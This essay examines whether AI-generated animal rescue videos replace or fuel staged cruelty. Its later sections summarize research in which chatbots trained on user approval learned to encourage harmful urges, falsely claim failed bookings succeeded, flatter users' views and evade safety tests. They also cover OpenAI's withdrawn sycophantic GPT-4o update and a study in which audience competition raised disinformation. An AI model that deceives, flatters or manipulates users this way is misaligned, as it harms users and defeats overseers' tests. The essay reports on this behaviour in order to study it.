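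Some accounts label their videos as AI, but a label on the original post doesn't always prevent confusion. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Man Who Rescues, Raises, Releases Injured Polar Bear Cub* (2026) traced one video to an Instagram account that had labelled it. The account posted another video with a similar story the next day. Axios' *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (2025) reports that an AI video of rabbits on a trampoline also fooled many people.

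Creators can make money from AI-generated videos. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) features a YouTube creator whose AI-made videos follow an adventurous kitten. The same incentive extends beyond animal videos. In April 2026, PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts that mostly posted AI videos of American service members, many of them crying. The accounts had over 174,000 followers combined.

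### Why fakes might replace cruelty

Creators can generate a fake rescue video without using a real animal or risking arrest for cruelty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fake rescue videos earn creators a total of $20,000 a month and a staged video costs $50 to make. Creators will keep adding videos until each one earns only what it cost, which happens at 400 videos a month. If a generated video costs $2 and viewers watch it just as readily, creators will keep adding those until each video earns $2, and a staged video that costs $50 will then lose money.

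Generated video also gives people who want to copy a successful genuine rescue an alternative to staging one.

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform whose own AI content competes with human creators. Viewers divide their attention in proportion to quality, so AI content as good as all the human work combined takes half of it. Lower earnings can then discourage creators from investing in their work, which is usually a loss but would be a gain if the work involves hurting animals. The model also lets the platform pay creators whose content its AI system uses. If a real platform did this without checking how creators obtained their footage, people who stage rescues would have a second source of income.

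Nicola O'Brien of SMACC acknowledged on the RSPCA Australia podcast that one could argue AI is "potentially better because no real animals are being harmed". She still recommends treating AI-made rescues the same way as staged ones, by reporting them and not engaging with them.

### Why fakes might lead to more cruelty

Generated rescues could increase the demand for filmed ones. A recommender system that learns that someone likes watching puppies being saved may show them both kinds. In the example, let s be the share of the money that moves to generated videos and g the growth in the total:

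staged videos = 400 × (1 + g) × (1 − s)

If viewers can often tell the difference and only 30% of the money moves to generated videos, the remaining $14,000 still pays for 280 staged videos. The total would then have to grow by more than 43% before staging increased. If less money moved, less growth would be needed.

Four Paws, an animal welfare group, argues that viral fakes also make dangerous contact with animals seem normal or even desirable. This could do harm in the long run, but measuring that harm would require evidence about what viewers later do.

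Creators can also mix the two kinds. O'Brien described staged rescues with AI material blended in. A creator might put a real kitten in a hole and generate the snake with AI, which is better for the kitten than a real snake but still leaves it frightened in a hole. Someone running a sham shelter could add an injury to a picture of a healthy dog instead of breaking its leg, but still keep the dog in a filthy cage.

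Fake appeals can hurt animals indirectly by taking money from shelters that would have cared for them. O'Brien raised this concern, and Gamand warns in *How Fake AI Videos and Photos Hurt Animal Advocacy* that AI has made scammers' content nearly indistinguishable from real rescue work. Gamand also describes a page that spread false stories about dogs a California shelter was supposedly about to put down.

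Another AI video showed an older woman giving up her dog to the Oregon Humane Society, a real organisation. Its staff told Willamette Week that they would never show a person at that moment (*That Video of an Older Woman Surrendering Her Dog*, 2026). WIRED's *AI Slop Is Ruining Cute Animals on the Internet* reports that rescue agencies and wildlife groups are now asking for safeguards.

These reports make the damage to honest groups plausible, but they don't show how much money anyone lost.

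Some of the old advice to donors still works for AI-generated videos. Four Paws' *How to Spot AI-Generated Animal Rescue Images and Videos on Social Media* lists warning signs such as melting paws and distorted backgrounds, which better software will presumably eliminate. But it also lists a missing location, an unnamed vet and urgent requests for untraceable donations. Those signs don't depend on how someone made the video, so they apply equally to a generated dog and to a real one in Mityana.

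### Finding real animals among the fakes

Large numbers of generated rescue videos would make staged ones harder to investigate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rescue videos are staged, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 135 videos, and two thirds of them are staged. Now add 9,000 generated videos. If the classifier flags 5% of these too, it flags 585 videos in all, and only about 15% of them show a real animal that someone put in danger. The classifier would probably flag more than 5% of the generated videos, because they look more like staged rescues than most genuine footage does.

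Removing generated videos first would help, and Lead Stories found that online AI detectors rated the subway videos as highly likely to be AI-made. Videos that mix real and generated footage could defeat this. A detector might correctly flag a generated snake, and a moderator might then close the case without checking whether the kitten was real. Someone accused of cruelty could also claim that incriminating footage was AI-made, so investigators would need evidence that the animal existed. This makes microchips, vets' records and visits to the filming location more important.

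Generated videos may also make viewers worse at spotting staged ones. A researcher interviewed in The Wildlife Society's *AI videos reveal seeing should not be believing* says that AI videos usually don't show how real animals behave, and that they easily confuse children. Someone who has learned about pythons from such videos is less likely to notice that a real one is coiled strangely around its supposed prey.

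### What YouTube pays for

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality "AI slop" a top priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* cites a 2025 Guardian finding that about one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels centred on AI-made content.

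YouTube has also spelled out which "inauthentic content" can't earn money, in guidance that took effect on 16 July 2026. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars discussing sensitive topics. AI video in general can still earn money. Tubefilter (2026) describes the update as a clearer wording of existing rules, so it may not have changed what YouTube pays for.

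YouTube also restricts advertising revenue based on what a video shows. Since March 2026, according to its policy log, a video can't earn this revenue if it shows a young-looking subject, "whether human or non-human", in distress with shocking material such as gore. The rule should cover a video of a bleeding puppy, but a video of a puppy that is only wet and frightened can apparently still earn revenue.

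Animals could be harmed if YouTube applies its rules more strictly to generated videos than to filmed ones. A channel that stages a rescue every week is also repetitive and emotionally manipulative, and if reviewers withhold pay only from the generated versions, filming a real animal becomes relatively more profitable. In the example, banning all generated rescues could send their 30% of the money back to filmed ones and raise the number of staged videos from 280 to 400. A certificate that a real camera recorded the scene would have the same weakness, because a staged rescue would pass. Requiring proof of what happened to the animal would exclude both staged and generated rescues.

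### How to tell which effect is larger

No published study seems to have examined whether AI-generated rescue videos replace staged ones. They haven't replaced all of them. Lady Freethinker's researchers were still logging apparent staged rescues in May and June 2026, and police in Mityana were still finding injured dogs. Neither fact shows whether the number of animals hurt is rising or falling.

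An experiment could test whether generated rescue videos replace staged cruelty or feed demand for it. A platform could stop paying for generated rescues in some countries before others, in random order, and count new staged rescues aimed at viewers in each country. Where payments stopped, staging should rise if generated videos had been replacing it and fall if they had been feeding demand. The platform would have to count videos that blend real and generated footage separately, because their creators still use animals.

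Platforms could also track accounts that used to stage rescues and later began posting AI-generated ones, to see whether they filmed fewer animals afterwards. In Mityana, investigators could ask what shelters charge creators to film their dogs. A fall in that fee would suggest that creators had less use for real dogs, though police raids could also explain it.

Generated animals seem more likely to replace real ones where creators earn by the view, because viewers rarely check anything, while donors sometimes do. The British donor who got Russet into a clinic had to negotiate for a real dog, which a scammer with only generated pictures couldn't have produced.

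### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Developers have usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers. Users' ratings cost nothing and reflect what customers like, so companies have a commercial reason to use them as well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this might do to a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies these simulated users liked, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

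They used four settings:

- Users described a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted on the answer. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
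- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In a version of the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

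The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. In the booking setting, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Creators may likewise switch to less detectable fakes when moderators remove only the crudest ones.

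All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that harmful replies would often win approval. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setting unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The experiment is good evidence that training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback, even a rare one, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are among real users.

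### The update that OpenAI withdrew

About six months later, something similar happened in a product already in public use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to please people instead of giving better answers, as Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* explains.

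The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates their effect, so this isn't proven.

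Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and went ahead because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

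The people in OpenAI's test group used the changed model directly, so a better measure of its behaviour could have revealed the harm. A/B tests of a new ranking can miss the harm even with better measures, because creators mostly respond after the launch.

### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put language models in a position much closer to a creator's. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. One of their two training methods also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

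With that method, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. In the paper's most striking result, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, a relative increase of 189%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

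The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Harm then rose in only 13 of 20 combinations. For social media posts, the task most like making videos, harm rose in just two of eight, although the trained models still won more contests. So competing for an audience can make a model less honest, but the effect depends heavily on the audience.

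El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But the share of descriptions with false claims had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain the preference. Most of the improvement must have come from something harmless, such as better writing. In a staged rescue, however, the danger to the animal is much of what attracts viewers.

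### Where the comparison with creators breaks down

All of these systems reward approval or attention, but they differ in what changes and who gets hurt.

| Case | What earns the reward | Who or what adapts | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rescues | Engagement and donations | Independent creators | Animals, and donors who are cheated |
| Generated rescues | Engagement and donations | Independent creators, with new tools | Donors and honest shelters, possibly animals |
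| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs-up from simulated users | The model | The user, or other people if the user acts on bad advice |
| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | The model | Mainly the user |
| El and Zou | Being chosen by a simulated audience | The model | Buyers, voters and readers |

The comparison holds best for the reward itself. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking is as sincere as a viewer who gives five stars to a staged rescue, because neither knows what happened out of sight.

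The damage is easier to undo in a generative AI system than on a platform that ranks by engagement. OpenAI could restore an earlier model in a day, but restoring an earlier ranking formula doesn't reverse its effects on creators. They still have their followers, their donors and perhaps a cage full of dogs, and they know which scenes earned money. A developer can also test a new model with thousands of prompts before release, whereas a platform can only simulate how creators will respond to a new formula.

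The two cases also differ in whether the victims can report the harm. Users of a flattering chatbot can notice the flattery and complain, and their feedback helped OpenAI spot the problem. A platform learns of an animal's suffering only if a person reports it. However, creators can refuse to do something cruel, and courts can punish those who do it. Training has no such safeguard unless the developer builds one into the objective.

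The two kinds of loop could also combine. El and Zou discuss markets in which AI assistants buy things for people and sellers train their own models to persuade those assistants. Donors might ask an assistant to choose a dog shelter. People running sham shelters could then try different appeals and keep the ones that got them recommended, even if nobody retrained the assistant. As with staged rescues, people acting independently would be adapting to a system that can't check on the dogs.
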